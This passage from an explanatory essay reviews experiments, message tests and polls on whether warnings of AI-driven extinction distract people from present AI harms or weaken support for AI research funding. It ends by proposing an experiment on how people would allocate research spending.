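Swoboda and colleagues doubted that the warnings raised investment, and they found little support for the other three effects. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, so AI executives' prominence needs no special explanation. AI companies still worry about present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In the same year, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. But one governor's choices can't establish how the warnings affect other politicians.

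They rejected the second premise too, because attention and money are not always in fixed supply. They conceded that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from a model's training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Their version of the argument leaves out the simplest form of distraction, in which a funder with a fixed budget moves money from one kind of research to the other. They do cite a 2023 analysis that found AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. That is the right kind of evidence, but the analysis came too early to show what funders did in the years after the statement on extinction.

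The warnings have not taken over AI researchers' own worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. But researchers often study what they can get funding for, so their worries don't reliably show what their grants support.

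### What headlines did to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which kept them from picking only the results they liked.

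In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated up to three things: how capable AI is of causing a given harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

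| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
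| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously if the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will find some differences by luck.

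The headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction, raising their concern by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which only just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The June experiment was a better test, because it had more participants and they rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its results are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. But all of the June participants were American, while half of those in May were British. If the headlines distracted only British readers, that would explain why the fall appeared in May but not in June.

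People also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after reading about extinction.

The experiments have two limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing such warnings for years. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what individuals worry about, not how institutions divide money. People can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a foundation that funds work on one has less money left for the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce "alertness to present problems". To test the claim about money, researchers could take foundations that began funding work on extinction risk after 2022 and compare their later grants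 for work on present harms with those of similar foundations that didn't.

### Which warnings make people want to act

People can worry about something and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

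Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Their best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how strong each one is. Even if all 18 would have led people to contact their representatives, one theme would still have come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they admit they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

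#### The British trial

The British study that Ng cited was almost certainly a trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Ng credited the blog AI Panic, which covered a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, according to Reletter's *AI Panic*. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said it wanted to learn how to turn passive concern into participation.

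*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which makes the trial more convincing than one that only asked people what they would do.

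Messages about jobs came first in the American test but far behind messages about the environment in the British one. These results don't contradict each other, because the American test had no messages about the environment. Messages about extinction came last in both tests, even though both research teams were trying to help people who campaign about AI's risks.

Other evidence suggests that warnings of extinction have made little impression. In a survey for Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the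 British summit. Searches rose in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot.

It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI is growing. The essay reports that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. It cites a survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, but describe concern as steady at around 60%. Differences in the survey questions may explain the gap.

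Campaigners may also find better ways to give the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about extinction were recruiting people who make videos about subjects like romance novels. Viewers might listen to a warning from a familiar person that they would ignore in an anonymous survey message. Neither message test measured the effect of a familiar speaker.

### What this means for the funding-loss argument

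If warnings of extinction move so few people, they have probably not reduced public support for AI research much. More immediate worries are a more likely cause of any lost support. According to the essay, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centres in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The opponents mostly object to water use, electricity bills and noise. These figures overstate the final loss, because a delayed data centre may still open later, but nobody has linked losses close to this size to fear of extinction.

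However, this doesn't mean that all warnings about the long term are harmless. Mass unemployment from more capable AI would also be a long-term effect, and people find warnings about jobs much more compelling than warnings about extinction. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted that Altman and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had both given bleak warnings about the disruption AI could bring. Axios thought such warnings helped companies raise money but frightened consumers. An AI executive who predicts that AI will soon do most office work may therefore reduce public support for the field more than a scientist who warns that AI might kill everyone.

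In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about existential risk also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. If that effect is real, warnings of extinction would help critics of present harms rather than distract from those harms, and would indirectly add a little to the opposition that Ng fears. The effect was smaller in June, when it could have been due to chance.

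The biggest gap in this evidence concerns the legislators Atkinson discusses. According to the essay, a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A message that fails with the public can therefore still succeed with a small audience that votes on laws and budgets. But supporting safety measures is different from wanting to spend less on AI research.

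### Polls on regulation and the pace of AI

Most people in Britain and the United States want more regulation of AI, and many would accept slower progress to get it. The essay reports that 89% of Britons favour an independent regulator with enforcement powers. It also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules to keep AI safe and data secure, "even if it means developing capabilities at a slower rate".

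The wording makes the Gallup result hard to interpret. Someone who fears only the theft of her bank details could support rules for "AI safety and data security", and so could someone who fears extinction. Supporting such rules doesn't imply that either person wants the government to spend less on research. They might want it to spend more, since making AI safe takes research.

British polling suggests that concern about jobs is an important reason people want to slow AI down. Euronews (2026) reported on a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, reported that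 a majority supported slowing AI down to protect jobs.

People may act less negatively towards AI than their opinions suggest. In the King's survey, 48% of the public said they would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it, but more people expected to use it in future (43%) than not (26%). Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people rank AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A legislator could therefore ignore most of this discontent until it became tied to something voters cared about more, such as their electricity bills.

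### An experiment on research spending

None of these polls or experiments measured how warnings affect support for spending on AI research. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a warning of extinction, a warning about jobs, an article about AI's benefits, or nothing. Everyone would then divide $100 of public research money among four purposes. Because the total is fixed, people would have to choose between purposes, as funders do. They didn't have to make such a choice when Hoes and Gilardi asked about their worries.

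The same experiment could test several of the claims about alarm at once. The table shows invented results that would support each one.

| Invented result after a warning of extinction | More capable AI | Controlling future AI | AI's present harms | Other science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning has no effect | $40 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Atkinson is right: people pay for control and not for progress | $25 | $20 | $20 | $35 |
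| Huang is right: people pay less for AI of every kind | $30 | $5 | $15 | $50 |
| The distraction hypothesis is right | $40 | $20 | $10 | $30 |

Researchers should also ask people whether the government should spend more, less or about the same on AI research, because a warning might make people want to cut the research budget as a whole. If half of the control group wanted more spending, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points, and almost 10,000 in each to detect a fall of two.

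They should then ask everyone again a month later. Congress sets research budgets once a year, so a change of opinion that disappeared within a few weeks would probably not cost anyone a grant.
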